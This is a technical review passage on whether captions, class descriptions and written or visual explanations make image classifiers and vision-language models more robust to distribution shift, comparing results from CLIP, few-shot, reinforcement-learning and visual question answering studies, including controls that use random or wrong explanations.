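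Fang and colleagues found that neither the number of training images nor contrastive learning alone could explain CLIP's advantage in effective robustness. Earlier work had shown that training on a random fraction of a dataset changes accuracy but not effective robustness, and contrastive methods that learn from ImageNet's images without text showed little or no effective robustness. The researchers concluded that the main cause was the variety of the training images, and that captions help indirectly by making it easy to train on varied images that nobody has labelled.

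*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) supports the first finding. CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions had no effective robustness and typically lost more than half their accuracy on shifted data. Those trained on larger web datasets were robust, but became less so after further training on ImageNet.

The null result covers only certain captions and images. In Xue and colleagues' theory, captions must supply details such as what distinguishes one payphone from another, which Flickr titles seldom describe. ImageNet also consists almost entirely of photographs, so its captions could teach a model little about sketches.

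### Captions as labels and as a filter

In *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) argue that captions and the way a model uses them matter more than Fang and colleagues concluded. They use "caption supervision" to mean any training that gets its targets from captions. CLIP does this with a text encoder and a contrastive loss. A simpler method searches each caption for class names, as in the YFCC experiment, and trains an ordinary classifier on the matches.

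Their first argument is that the training loss matters even when the images come from the same source. On two web datasets, LAION-15M and CC12M, classifiers trained on matched names were sometimes more robust than CLIP-style models, but on YFCC they were always less robust. If the images alone determined robustness, the choice of loss should not have affected it.

The second argument concerns filtering. Feuer and colleagues trained CLIP-style models on sets of about two million YFCC images. A model trained on randomly selected images reached 11.9% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 5.4% on shifted data. A model trained on images whose captions matched an improved list of class names reached 16.7% and 10.8%. Both used the same loss and about the same number of images, so choosing images by their captions doubled accuracy under shift.

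Their third argument is that the models in earlier studies had low accuracy, and a trend among models with 30% accuracy may not continue at 80%, especially when the models use different losses. They therefore built CaptionNet, a group of datasets for 100 ImageNet classes, with more than 50,000 newly labelled images. Because there are only 100 classes, ordinary classifiers can reach high accuracy with little data. In the table, "shifted" is the mean accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet. The classifiers used human labels where these existed and labels from name matching elsewhere.

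| Training data | Images | CLIP-style, ordinary (%) | CLIP-style, shifted (%) | Classifier, ordinary (%) | Classifier, shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 124,000 | 57.4 | 21.7 | 80.1 | 33.3 |
| LAION-100 | 454,000 | 40.2 | 24.4 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet-100 and LAION-100 | 578,000 | 58.3 | 31.7 | 81.1 | 43.8 |
| ImageNet-100, OpenImages-100 and LAION-100 | 713,000 | 53.0 | 29.6 | 83.3 | 54.6 |
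| ImageNet-100 and YFCC images from 1,000 classes | 4.1 million | 69.8 | 32.7 | 55.3 | 17.9 |

Classifiers did much better when they had some clean labels, but learned nothing from LAION-100, where the only labels came from matching names. CLIP-style models could learn from this noisy text. They also improved when the training data included images of classes outside the test, while the classifier got worse.

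The words around the class names also carried some information. When Feuer and colleagues removed every word that did not appear in a class name or prompt, the CLIP-style model's ordinary accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 57.4% to 47.6%, and its shifted accuracy from 21.7% to 17.7%. This is consistent with Fang and colleagues' finding that their model did better with bare class names than with Flickr text. Fang's templates gave every image its correct label, whereas removing words leaves an image with no useful text if its caption never named the class. The ratio of shifted to ordinary accuracy barely changed, from 0.378 to 0.372, so the extra words mainly helped accuracy in general.

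Feuer and colleagues overstate some of their results. In their table, the CLIP model trained on 400 million images is 90.0% accurate on the ordinary test and their best small classifier is 83.4% accurate, but they write that the classifier was more accurate. CLIP is also much more accurate on shifted data, at 70.7% compared with 54.6% for the best classifier.

The results also support much of Fang and colleagues' conclusion. Adding OpenImages and LAION images to ImageNet-100 raised the classifier's ordinary accuracy by 3.2 points and its accuracy under distribution shift by 21.3 points, without a text encoder. Feuer and colleagues conclude that captions help mainly as a way to select and label images.

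The two studies disagree about YFCC, where Fang and colleagues' classifier was about as robust as CLIP but Feuer and colleagues' classifiers were always less robust. This is probably because Fang and colleagues first trained their encoder on all 15 million images and used matched names only afterwards, whereas training a classifier only on matched images leaves out the other 89%. If so, a text encoder and image-only pretraining are both ways to learn from images that name matching would discard. That would not explain why matched names sometimes did better than the contrastive loss on LAION and CC12M, so the loss also seems to matter, though neither loss always gives the more robust model.

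### Captions compared with images alone

Class labels are also a form of language, since people chose the classes and named them. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues, 2022) therefore compared training with captions to training with no labels at all. It compared CLIP, which pairs an image with a caption, to SimCLR, which pairs an image with an altered copy of itself, because the two methods use nearly the same loss. Both used the same images, image encoder and image alterations. With CLIP's usual alterations, which only resize and crop, CLIP's average accuracy fell by 10% and SimCLR's by 50%, so using those for both methods could have greatly exaggerated the value of captions.

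After training, they froze each encoder and trained linear classifiers on its features for 12 new tasks, such as recognizing cars, flowers and food. They first trained the models on COCO, a collection of about 120,000 images, each with five careful human-written captions. SimCLR averaged 56.0% and CLIP 57.5%. When they trained CLIP with one of the five captions picked at random each time an image appeared, its average rose to 61.3%.

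Other captions made results worse: with 100,000 images from YFCC, SimCLR averaged 55.5% and CLIP only 34.7%. When Santurkar and colleagues replaced the Flickr text with captions written by BLIP, a captioning model, CLIP rose to 54.8% on the same images. With five BLIP captions per image, it reached 58.8%. The content of the captions clearly mattered, but BLIP had learned from other captioned images, so its captions also brought in knowledge from outside the 100,000 images.

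The effect of captions also depended on the number of training images. Captions made the features worse when there were fewer than about 50,000 images from COCO, 200,000 from Conceptual Captions or 500,000 from YFCC. Above those sizes, CLIP did better than SimCLR, even when SimCLR was given more images.

Santurkar and colleagues also generated captions from COCO's object labels. CLIP averaged 59.2% when these captions listed every object and always used the same word for each type of object, more than with one human caption per image. It averaged 56.6% when the captions used random synonyms and left out some objects. Human captions were better only when each image had several. They evidently contain useful information beyond the names of objects, but a model needs more than one wording per image to extract it.

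These results do not contradict Fang and colleagues' null result, because Santurkar and colleagues compared captions with image-only training, not with labels, and measured how well features transfer to new tasks, not effective robustness. A model can have better features for recognizing flowers and still lose just as much accuracy when it is tested on sketches instead of photographs.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale with DINO, another image-only method. They trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million web images, with the same architecture and the same number of passes through the data. They also tested the encoders with linear classifiers:

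| Test | CLIP (%) | DINO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 53.0 | 53.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10.1 (a new test set for CIFAR-10) | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Stanford Cars | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| Bird species | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| Flowers | 78.7 | 80.7 |

From ImageNet to ImageNetV2, accuracy fell by almost the same amount for CLIP (12.8 points) and DINO (12.9). On the CIFAR pair, CLIP lost slightly more. CLIP's large advantage was in distinguishing car models and bird species. In a larger system that answers questions about images, CLIP's encoder also did better than DINO's on questions about text in the picture (47.5% vs. 40.0%), but the two were about equal on most other questions. Replacing CLIP's text encoder with a large pretrained language model did not improve the system.

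The table helps explain Santurkar and colleagues' average. Language supervision helps much more with some tasks than with others, so its average benefit depends on which tasks the researchers choose.

But this is a weak test of robustness. ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1 are mild shifts, and training a linear classifier on ImageNet's labels may hide an advantage that CLIP has when it classifies from text prompts. Liu and colleagues' figures for the released models suggest that it does. With a linear classifier, the released CLIP falls from 79.5% on ImageNet to 68.9% on ImageNetV2, a loss of 10.6 points, and the released DINO loses the same amount. Because even the released CLIP is no more robust than the released DINO by this measure, the matched result cannot show whether captions help when CLIP is used with prompts.

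### Mixing photographs with drawings

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) controlled the styles of picture in the training data to test which kinds of variety CLIP needs to be robust. They started with ImageNet-Captions and other photographs, then added clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and quickdraw images, which are very simple doodles. They kept the total number of images similar and trained both CLIP models and ordinary classifiers.

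Every test used the same 15 classes, such as lions and pizzas, in one of the added styles. In one condition, the models trained only on photographs. In another, they trained on every style except the tested one. A third condition, which tests compositional generalization, also included images in the tested style, but none of those images showed the 15 test classes. For example, a model might train on photographs of lions and sketches of dogs but no sketches of lions.

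| Training images | Model | Clipart (%) | Painting (%) | Quickdraw (%) | Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly photographs | CLIP | 20.3 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Mostly photographs | Classifier | 17.6 | 32.6 | 0.7 | 15.0 |
| Every style except the tested one | CLIP | 27.4 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Every style except the tested one | Classifier | 30.8 | 35.7 | 10.1 | 27.4 |
| Every style, without test classes in the tested style | CLIP | 27.6 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
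| Every style, without test classes in the tested style | Classifier | 25.0 | 28.6 | 0.7 | 22.2 |

Adding other styles raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points for CLIP and 12.4 for the classifier. Under the same conditions, the two models differed by only 2.7 to 5.9 points. For sketches, the choice of images therefore mattered more than the choice between captions and labels, as Fang and colleagues had argued. But the added styles made almost no difference for paintings, and both models still failed on most doodles.

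Kempf and colleagues concluded that CLIP was consistently a little more robust than the classifiers, though they noted that classifiers sometimes matched it when the tested style was missing from training. However, when the tested style was left out, the classifier had higher raw accuracy in four of the five styles, including infographics, although some of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. CLIP's advantage is clearer when the models had seen part of the tested style.

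In that condition, both models did worse on sketches of lions and pizzas after training on sketches of other classes than after training on no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that when all the training sketches belong to certain classes, the model learns the shortcut of predicting one of those classes for any sketch. When they replaced these sketches with sketches of classes that were not possible answers in the test, CLIP's accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, and the classifier's from 22.2% to 30.1%. The gains were similar, so captions did not protect CLIP from the shortcut. A CLIP model trained on sketches of the test classes reached 44.3%.

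They suggest that rich captions explain CLIP's advantage. But the drawings had no captions, so the researchers made them from templates, such as "a sketch of a" or "an image of a" followed by the class name. Only the photographs could have had rich captions. About half of the templates also named the style, which the classifier's labels did not, and this may have helped CLIP separate style from class.

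CLIP recognized 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% of doodles from other classes. Style words in the captions could not explain this failure. When Kempf and colleagues removed them, CLIP's vectors for doodles moved closer to those for other pictures, but accuracy on doodles from the other classes fell to 0.7%. Inside the encoder, doodles still shared fewer important neurons with other styles. A model can therefore give two kinds of picture similar vectors even if it processes them differently, and what CLIP learned about lions from photographs does not carry over to doodles.

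### Guidance from a language model without captions

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, October 2026) compares classifiers trained on the same labelled images with and without help from a frozen language model. It doesn't use captions for individual images. In the explicit version, the language model turns a description of each class into a vector. An extra loss then pushes the similarities between image vectors towards the similarities between their class descriptions, so two kinds of dog end up closer together than a dog and a bus. In the implicit version, image features pass through a frozen part of the language model before classification.

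Explicit guidance raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 10.6% to 15.0% and on ImageNet-A from 1.9% to 2.9%. Accuracy on TinyImageNet, the training dataset, also rose from 58.7% to 65.6%. Gowda and colleagues did not calculate effective robustness, so the gains under distribution shift may simply reflect a better classifier.

Their evidence on shortcuts is stronger. In one set of face photographs, almost all the women in training were blonde and almost all the men were not. Without guidance, the classifier recognized 27.7% of non-blonde women. Explicit guidance raised this to 47.7% and implicit guidance to 53.8%. Accuracy on blonde women rose only from 92.2% to 95.2% and 96.8%, respectively. Gains on birds with misleading backgrounds were smaller. For waterbirds on land, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 18.2% with explicit guidance and 20.2% with implicit guidance.

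Explicit guidance made the model more robust to adversarial attacks at every strength tested. Implicit guidance made it less robust to weak attacks but more robust to strong ones. The results for implicit guidance are harder to interpret because that model also had extra layers and a different training algorithm.

Even the explicit version does not show that the meaning of the descriptions caused the gains. All images of a class share one description, so the extra loss pulls them together regardless of its meaning. A random vector for each class would do the same, and the main experiments do not include that control.

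## Training models to give reasons for what they see

Language can influence a model more directly when the model has to produce explanations itself. To measure the effect, researchers train one model on answers alone and another on answers and explanations, then compare the two. In many of these systems, a separate part generates the explanations, and researchers can remove it after training. Any benefit that remains must come from how training on explanations changed the rest of the model.

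### Learning from a few examples

In *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019) studied models that must learn a new class from very few images. One photograph of a robin does not show whether the red belly or the branch matters for identifying the class, but a description can.

Their baseline turns each example image into a vector and averages the vectors of a class into a prototype. It then assigns a new image to the class with the most similar prototype. Mu and colleagues added a text generator that had to write a description of the class from its prototype. The training loss is

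$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

The first term penalizes wrong classifications, the second penalizes the generator for giving the human description a low probability, and $\lambda$ balances the two. The generator can reliably write "red belly" only if the prototype contains information about the belly, so the second term pushes the image encoder to keep that information. Mu and colleagues discarded the generator after training, and the new classes in the test had no descriptions.

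In one test, the model saw four artificial images of the same spatial relation between coloured shapes and decided whether another image also showed it. Learning to write descriptions raised accuracy from 60.6% to 67.3%. In the other test, the model chose between five bird species after seeing one photograph of each, and the same training raised accuracy from 58.0% to 61.2%. Twenty descriptions per species were enough for most of this gain. The species were new, but the photographs were of the same kind as in training, so the bird test does not measure robustness to a change of style or background.

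Mu and colleagues also tested L3, an earlier method that writes a description of the example images and classifies new images by comparing them with that description. L3 did almost as well on the shapes (66.6%), but on the birds it reached only 54.0%, worse than the model trained without language. Some of its descriptions were wrong, for example about the colour of a beak. The researchers concluded that language had helped by shaping the image encoder, and that making decisions through words could cancel the benefit.

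### Steering an agent between features

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, used explanations to train reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The agents moved around a simulated room with four objects and had to pick the odd one out. For example, one object might be green and the other three purple. The objects matched in pairs on other features, such as shape, so the agent had to compare all four to find the unique one.

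Each agent had a visual encoder, a memory, and several output heads, which are small networks that read from the memory. One head chose actions, and another, the explanation head, learned to predict sentences generated by the simulation. When the agent faced an object, the sentence named the object's features. After the agent made a choice, the sentence gave the reason the choice was right or wrong. The agent did not receive the sentences as input and did not need them in the test.

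Explanations raised accuracy from 61.9% to 91.3% in a two-dimensional room and from 29.5% to 92.7% in a three-dimensional one. Without explanations, agents in the two-dimensional room learned to use position and, to some extent, colour, but hardly learned shape or texture.

A second experiment tested whether explanations affect which shortcuts agents learn. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so each feature alone predicted the reward perfectly. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, so the agent's choice showed which feature it used. Some agents trained without explanations, and others trained with explanations that mentioned only one of the three features.

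| Feature | Agents that chose by it without explanations (%) | Agents that chose by it when explanations named it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4 | 95.5 |
| Shape | 24.2 | 87.5 |
| Texture | 15.4 | 86.2 |

These percentages are averages over test choices in only three training runs per condition, but the differences between conditions are far larger than the variation between runs.

The explanations could separate the features because specific colours and shapes varied independently across episodes. To predict the word "red", an agent had to detect red in objects of many shapes. Lampinen and colleagues describe this as disentangling the features, but they measured the agents' choices, not their internal representations.

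The experiment also implies that an explanation naming the wrong feature should steer an agent just as well. The training rewards did not make shape a better choice than texture. If the designers had wanted agents to use shape, the explanations about texture would have been wrong, and the agents would still have followed them in 86.2% of tests. Likewise, an annotator who wrongly explains that a bird is a waterbird because the background is water could teach a model that shortcut. Explanations can therefore make a model more robust only if their writer knows which features will remain reliable. However, the explanations in this experiment never conflicted with the rewards, and an agent might learn to ignore an explanation if following it did not earn a reward.

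Lampinen and colleagues also tried giving the agent explanations as input, but it did no better than with no explanations. When the agent also had to predict the explanations, having them as input reduced the benefit of predicting them, probably because the agent could copy them without learning anything about the task.

The timing of the explanations also mattered. Agents in the two-dimensional room learned much more slowly when the sentences were true of objects in the room but appeared at random moments, although they eventually did about as well as with ordinary explanations. In a harder task, agents had to change objects' features to discover which feature earned the reward. Only explanations tied to the agent's behaviour worked here, raising accuracy on the hardest version from 24.6% to 90.5%. Random explanations unrelated to the room did not help in any of these tasks, but the researchers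 did not try them in the shortcut experiment.

### Birds in photographs, cartoons and paintings

Min, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Visual Representations with Texts for Domain Generalization*, tested explanations under distribution shift. They took the bird photographs that Hendricks and colleagues had used, with human descriptions of each bird, and used image-processing software to make versions in the style of Monet, watercolours and cartoons. They trained models on three of the four styles, counting the photographs as one, and tested them on the fourth.

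They added two modules to an ordinary classifier. The first, a joint embedder, pulls each image's vector towards the vector of its description. If $x$ is the image vector, $v$ is the text vector, and $g$ and $f$ are learned functions that map them into a shared space, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \lVert f(v)-g(x)\rVert_2 - \sum_i y_i\log\tilde y_i$$

The first term is the distance between image and text. The second is an ordinary classification loss for the mapped image vector, where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct species and 0 for the others, and $\tilde y_i$ is the predicted probability. This term also keeps the system from mapping everything to the same point.

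The second module, an explanation generator, writes a description from the image features and the predicted species. As in the system of Hendricks and colleagues, it earns a reward when another classifier can identify the species from the sentence. The full loss combines both modules with the main classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda_{\text{align}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+\lambda_{\text{expl}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$$

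In the main experiments, both weights were 1. The classifier needs neither module after training.

| Training method | Mean accuracy on the unseen style (%) |
|---|---|
| Images and labels only | 45.5 |
| CORAL, the best method without text | 55.4 |
| Explanation generator only | 49.3 |
| Joint embedder only | 56.1 |
| Both modules | 57.0 |
| Both modules, one sentence per species | 56.5 |

The full method improved on plain training by 11.5 points. But CORAL, which makes the statistics of image features similar across styles, improved on it by 9.9 points without any text. Learning to write explanations added only 0.9 points when the model already had the joint embedder.

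The details of individual descriptions also mattered little, since using the same sentence for every image of a species lowered the score by only 0.5 points. As with Gowda and colleagues' class descriptions, an arbitrary vector for each species might have a similar effect, but the comparisons did not include this control.

The text vectors came from CLIP's text encoder, but any information it carried about how birds look in different styles explains little of the gain. Accuracy was 56.3% with encoders trained only on text, and 56.6% when Min and colleagues used their own explanation generator as the text encoder.

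The artificial styles are a greater limitation, because the software repaints a photograph and leaves much of its composition in place, whereas a human cartoonist redraws the bird. The test is therefore a better measure of robustness to changes in colour and texture than of whether the model has stopped relying on the background.

The gain over plain training was much smaller on five standard collections, most of them with shifts that did not come from style-transfer software. Average accuracy rose from 63.3% to 65.2%, compared with 64.6% for CORAL. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the method was slightly worse than plain training (85.1% vs. 85.5%). These experiments used dictionary definitions of the classes instead of descriptions of the images, which may also have reduced the benefit, because a definition can mention a feature, such as a spotted coat,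 that isn't visible in the photograph.

Min and colleagues plotted the learned vectors and found that images of the same species in different styles lay closer together than they did with plain training. This is evidence that the vectors are invariant to style, but not that they are disentangled.

### Written reasons and marked regions

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MEGL*, trained image classifiers on written and visual explanations. They adapted Park and colleagues' datasets so that each image had a written reason and some also had a human outline of the relevant region. Their system computes a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the classifier, and trains the classifier to bring this map closer to the human outline. It also has a language model try to reproduce the human reason from the classifier's features and the highlighted image, and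 uses the language model's errors to adjust the classifier.

With a vision transformer, a common type of image encoder, the results for recognizing objects were:

| Training method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 78.58 |
| Labels and outlined regions | 82.06 |
| Labels and written reasons | 82.20 |
| Labels, regions and reasons | 82.34 |
| Full system | 83.17 |

The full system also uses the average human outline as a rough guide for images without their own outline. With a smaller encoder, ResNet18, the full system improved accuracy by only 1.5 points, from 72.65% to 74.13%.

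Written reasons and marked regions were about equally useful, and combining them added almost nothing. The accuracies are consistent with a test set of about 720 images, in which case the three middle rows differ by only one image each. The two kinds of explanation may have taught the classifier the same thing, or both may have helped just by giving it an extra task to learn.

All the test images came from the same source as the training images, so the gains are in ordinary accuracy. LLaVA, a much larger model that accepts images and text, improved only slightly at recognizing objects when fine-tuned to give reasons with its answers (from 82.20% to 82.33%). It improved more at recognizing actions (from 85.95% to 87.89%).

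### Vision-language models that reason before answering

Models like LLaVA can write a chain of reasoning before they answer, so they can learn from explanations without an added module. But the answer then depends on the words before it, as in L3. *Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLMs for Domain Generalization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of training under distribution shift.

GPT-4o wrote a reasoning chain for each training image without being given the label. Each chain contains a summary of the task, a description of the image, reasoning about it, a check of that reasoning and a conclusion. Two sizes of InternVL3, an open vision-language model, were then fine-tuned, and were tested on images from a new setting. One dataset contains photos of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at four locations, with one location held out for the test. The other, OfficeHome, contains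 images of everyday objects in four styles, with one style held out. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Training method | Smaller model, animals (%) | Smaller model, objects (%) | Larger model, animals (%) | Larger model, objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 66.47 | 89.16 | 66.69 | 89.39 |
| Reasoning only | 66.00 | 88.60 | 64.56 | 88.76 |
| Labels and reasoning | 68.74 | 90.43 | 67.19 | 90.58 |
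| Labels and reasoning, then the model's own reasoning | 70.94 | 91.08 | 70.65 | 91.73 |

Training on reasoning alone gave worse results than training on labels in every column. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning a long text before the label. GPT-4o's reasoning chains often described the background and the camera's viewpoint, and the trained model had difficulty reproducing these details.

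Models trained both to answer directly and to write a chain of reasoning scored between 0.5 and 2.3 points higher than models trained on labels alone. Practising direct answers kept the label easy to learn. GPT-4o, the teacher, identified only 60.49% of the animals, fewer than the models trained on labels did, so the gain cannot come from copying a more accurate model's answers.

The largest gains came after the model began to learn from its own reasoning. It wrote new chains for the training images, kept those that ended in the correct label, and trained on them together with the labels. Xu and colleagues repeated this three times, but most of the improvement came in the first round. The model's own chains were shorter and focused on the animal's category, so the most detailed explanations were not the most useful. We can't tell from the final row how much of the gain came from the reasoning,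 because these rounds also gave the model more training and the results do not include a model trained for the same number of extra rounds with labels alone.

Xu and colleagues argue that reasoning helps because reasoning chains vary less between locations than images do. With CLIP's encoders, the average distance between locations was 0.239 for images and 0.099 for reasoning chains. But the image and text encoders can spread their vectors out by different amounts, so these distances are not directly comparable. Chains that name the same animal will also resemble each other even if the rest of their reasoning is poor.

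*Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (Zhu, Su and Liu, 2026) reports a larger loss of accuracy from training on reasoning, on ordinary test images. The researchers fine-tuned a small vision-language model to distinguish types of aircraft, flowers, cars and pets, using four examples per class. Average accuracy was 80.2% after training on answers and 72.0% after training on GPT-4o's reasoning. Most of this drop came from cars, where accuracy fell from 80.0% to 52.3%. For flowers and pets, the difference was less than half a point.

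Zhu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and let the model develop its own reasoning. Accuracy fell when they required longer reasoning. Their best version reached 86.5%, compared with 85.2% when they prompted for an answer only, but its reward favoured reasoning of at most ten characters, which is a word or two. This small advantage therefore provides little evidence about the value of explanations.

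Other recent work supports the same conclusion for tasks that depend mainly on perception. In *Learning to Group and Order* (2026), asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the accuracy of two vision-language models, so the researchers trained their own system on answers only. The system in *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) also learns to answer directly.

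Reasoning looks more useful under distribution shift when the task needs several steps. In *Reason-RFT* (2025), a method that combines reasoning with reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning on answers by 12% or 17%, depending on the model's size, in counting tests outside the training domain. *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning helped little outside the training domain and sometimes did harm, while reinforcement learning generalized well. According to the *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025), a model fine-tuned on examples of reasoning learned their style but scored 65.4 on questions outside its training domain, compared with 74.5 after reinforcement learning. These comparisons change the training method as well as the use of reasoning, so they don't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

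The accuracy of the reasons may matter too. Some models learn from their own written reasoning whenever it leads to a correct answer. *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training* (2026) reports that such models learned to omit or invent visual details, and that checking the reasoning against the image before training on it improved results outside the training domain. This is better evidence that the content of explanations matters, although the check also changes which examples the model learns from.

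### Meaning, extra training and extra information

A model trained to give explanations has more to predict, which can improve training even if the explanations are meaningless. The explanations also give the model information that the labels do not contain. Comparing models trained with and without explanations does not separate these two effects.

Lampinen and colleagues have some evidence that explanations do more than give a model extra things to predict. In the two-dimensional room, their agents also learned to reconstruct the images they saw, which gave them far more to predict than a short sentence. Agents with this task but no explanations still did poorly, while agents with explanations did well even without it. Having more to predict may still account for some of the gains in the bird and object classifiers.

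It is harder to tell whether the information has to come in words. Mu and colleagues expect labels for attributes, such as the colour of a bird's belly, to give similar gains. Lampinen and colleagues also think predicting something other than sentences could work as well. If so, explanations help by indicating which features matter, and language is just a convenient way for people to point them out.

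But learning the features separately may not be enough. Lampinen and colleagues also trained some agents to pick the object that matched a word such as "red", but this did not help them find the odd one out. Agents did much better when they predicted a sentence about an object while deciding whether to choose it. Mu and colleagues found that colour words alone helped less than full descriptions, but removing the other words also removed information about size and shape. To isolate the effect of language, researchers would need to give one model sentences and another the same facts as attribute labels.

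## Replacing the explanations with wrong or random ones

A scrambled control, which replaces the explanations with nonsense, can measure how much of a gain depends on their content. Three accuracies give the share of the gain that survives:

$$\text{surviving share}=\frac{a_{\text{scrambled}}-a_{\text{none}}}{a_{\text{true}}-a_{\text{none}}}$$

Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right without explanations, 70% with true ones and 67% with shuffled ones. Shuffled explanations then give 7 of the 10 percentage points gained with true ones, so the content of the explanations accounts for about 3 points.

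The accuracy without explanations is also needed, because wrong or random inputs can themselves help or harm a model. In *Zero-Shot Compositional Policy Learning via Language Grounding* (2020), random text could help an agent that acted on images and text, because the randomness made it explore more. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) tested how well vision-language models rate properties of words, such as concreteness. Showing a photograph that didn't match the word generally led to larger errors than showing no photograph. A study that compared only matched and mismatched photographs would therefore overstate the value of the matched ones.

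### Pointing a model to the wrong regions

If most training questions that begin with "Is there" have the answer "no", a visual question answering model can do well without using the image. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this shortcut with a distribution shift, in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test.

Two methods, HINT and SCR, try to make models look at the relevant part of the image instead. Both measure how sensitive an answer $a$ is to an image region, whose features form a vector $v_i$:

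$$S(a,v_i)=\mathbf{1}^\top\,\nabla_{v_i}P(a\mid \text{image, question})$$

HINT and SCR both measure a model's sensitivity to an image region by adding up how much the answer's probability changes with each feature of the region. HINT uses maps of where people looked, and penalizes the model if its sensitivities rank the regions in a different order from the maps. SCR uses Park and colleagues' written explanations to identify the influential regions. It penalizes the model if the right answer is more sensitive to another region than to these, or if a wrong answer is more sensitive than the right answer to the most influential region. Both methods raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 by 8 to 10 points.

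Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with wrong regions. In one version, they inverted the importance scores, so that a region with a score of 0.9 got 0.1. In another, they assigned random scores. They also tried a penalty that uses no regions at all and simply pushes the score of every possible answer towards zero, even the right one. The table gives accuracy on VQA-CPv2, with the last two columns showing two types of test question:

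| Training method | Training set (%) | Test set (%) | Yes/no questions (%) | Other questions, except counting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 |
| SCR, relevant regions | 75.9 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 |
| SCR, irrelevant regions | 75.7 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 |
| SCR, random regions | 70.0 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 |
| Penalty without regions | 78.0 | 48.9 | 69.8 | 47.8 |

The whole gain remained when the explanations were wrong or random. HINT scored 48.2% with relevant regions, 48.0% with irrelevant ones and 48.1% with random ones. Changing the random scores on every pass through the data made no difference, so the gain didn't depend on training the model to focus on the same wrong region each time.

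Shrestha and colleagues concluded that these methods work by making the model forget how often each answer occurred in training. In VQA-CPv2, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training set, and "yes" is more common in the test set. Suppose 70% of the training answers are "no" and 70% of the test answers are "yes". A model that always answers "no" gets 70% right in training and 30% in the test. If it forgets the training frequencies and gives each answer half the time at random, it gets about 50% on both, so its test accuracy rises by 20 points even though it has learned nothing about images.

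Three findings fit this account. Almost all of the gain came from yes/no questions, training accuracy fell, and the methods reduced accuracy on VQAv2, a version of the data without the change in answer frequencies. On VQAv2, the baseline scored 64.4%, while SCR scored 61.3% with relevant regions and 61.4% with random ones.

But forgetting alone would not raise yes/no accuracy above 70%. The baseline's bias towards "no" may have overridden some visual evidence it was already using, or the extra training may have made the model more likely to answer "yes".

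The penalty without regions lowers the highest answer scores most, so it reduces the score of a habitual "no" more than that of an unlikely "yes". If training continued until the model fitted the combined loss perfectly, the penalty would scale down all the scores and leave their order unchanged. Its benefit therefore probably depends on stopping training early, and Shrestha and colleagues report its accuracy after eight passes.

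Although the totals were equal, accuracy differed on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor a number. On these, SCR scored 48.0% with relevant regions and 45.1% with random ones, while the baseline scored 47.2%. Random regions did better on yes/no questions, which evened out the totals. The content of the explanations may therefore have helped slightly where answer frequencies mattered less, but most of the difference came from random regions lowering accuracy.

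Training with relevant regions also made the model more likely to rely on those regions. Even so, the region that most affected the answer was not among the three most relevant ones for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's.

### When the right regions do help

The null result does not extend to every method of this kind. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, used information about relevant regions in four ways. They trained a model to answer correctly when it saw only the relevant regions, to be unsure when it saw only the irrelevant ones, to give irrelevant regions no weight, and to match the annotated importance scores. The table shows accuracy on three test sets with changed answer frequencies:

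| Training method | CLEVR-XAI (%) | GQA (%) | VQA-HAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.80 | 31.80 | 28.76 |
| Labels, with random regions hidden | 39.08 | 31.65 | 29.34 |
| HINT's loss | 37.96 | 31.99 | 27.38 |
| SCR's loss | 37.31 | 31.61 | 28.26 |
| VisFIS, relevant regions | 43.78 | 34.88 | 31.21 |
| VisFIS, random regions | 33.28 | 29.93 | 27.51 |

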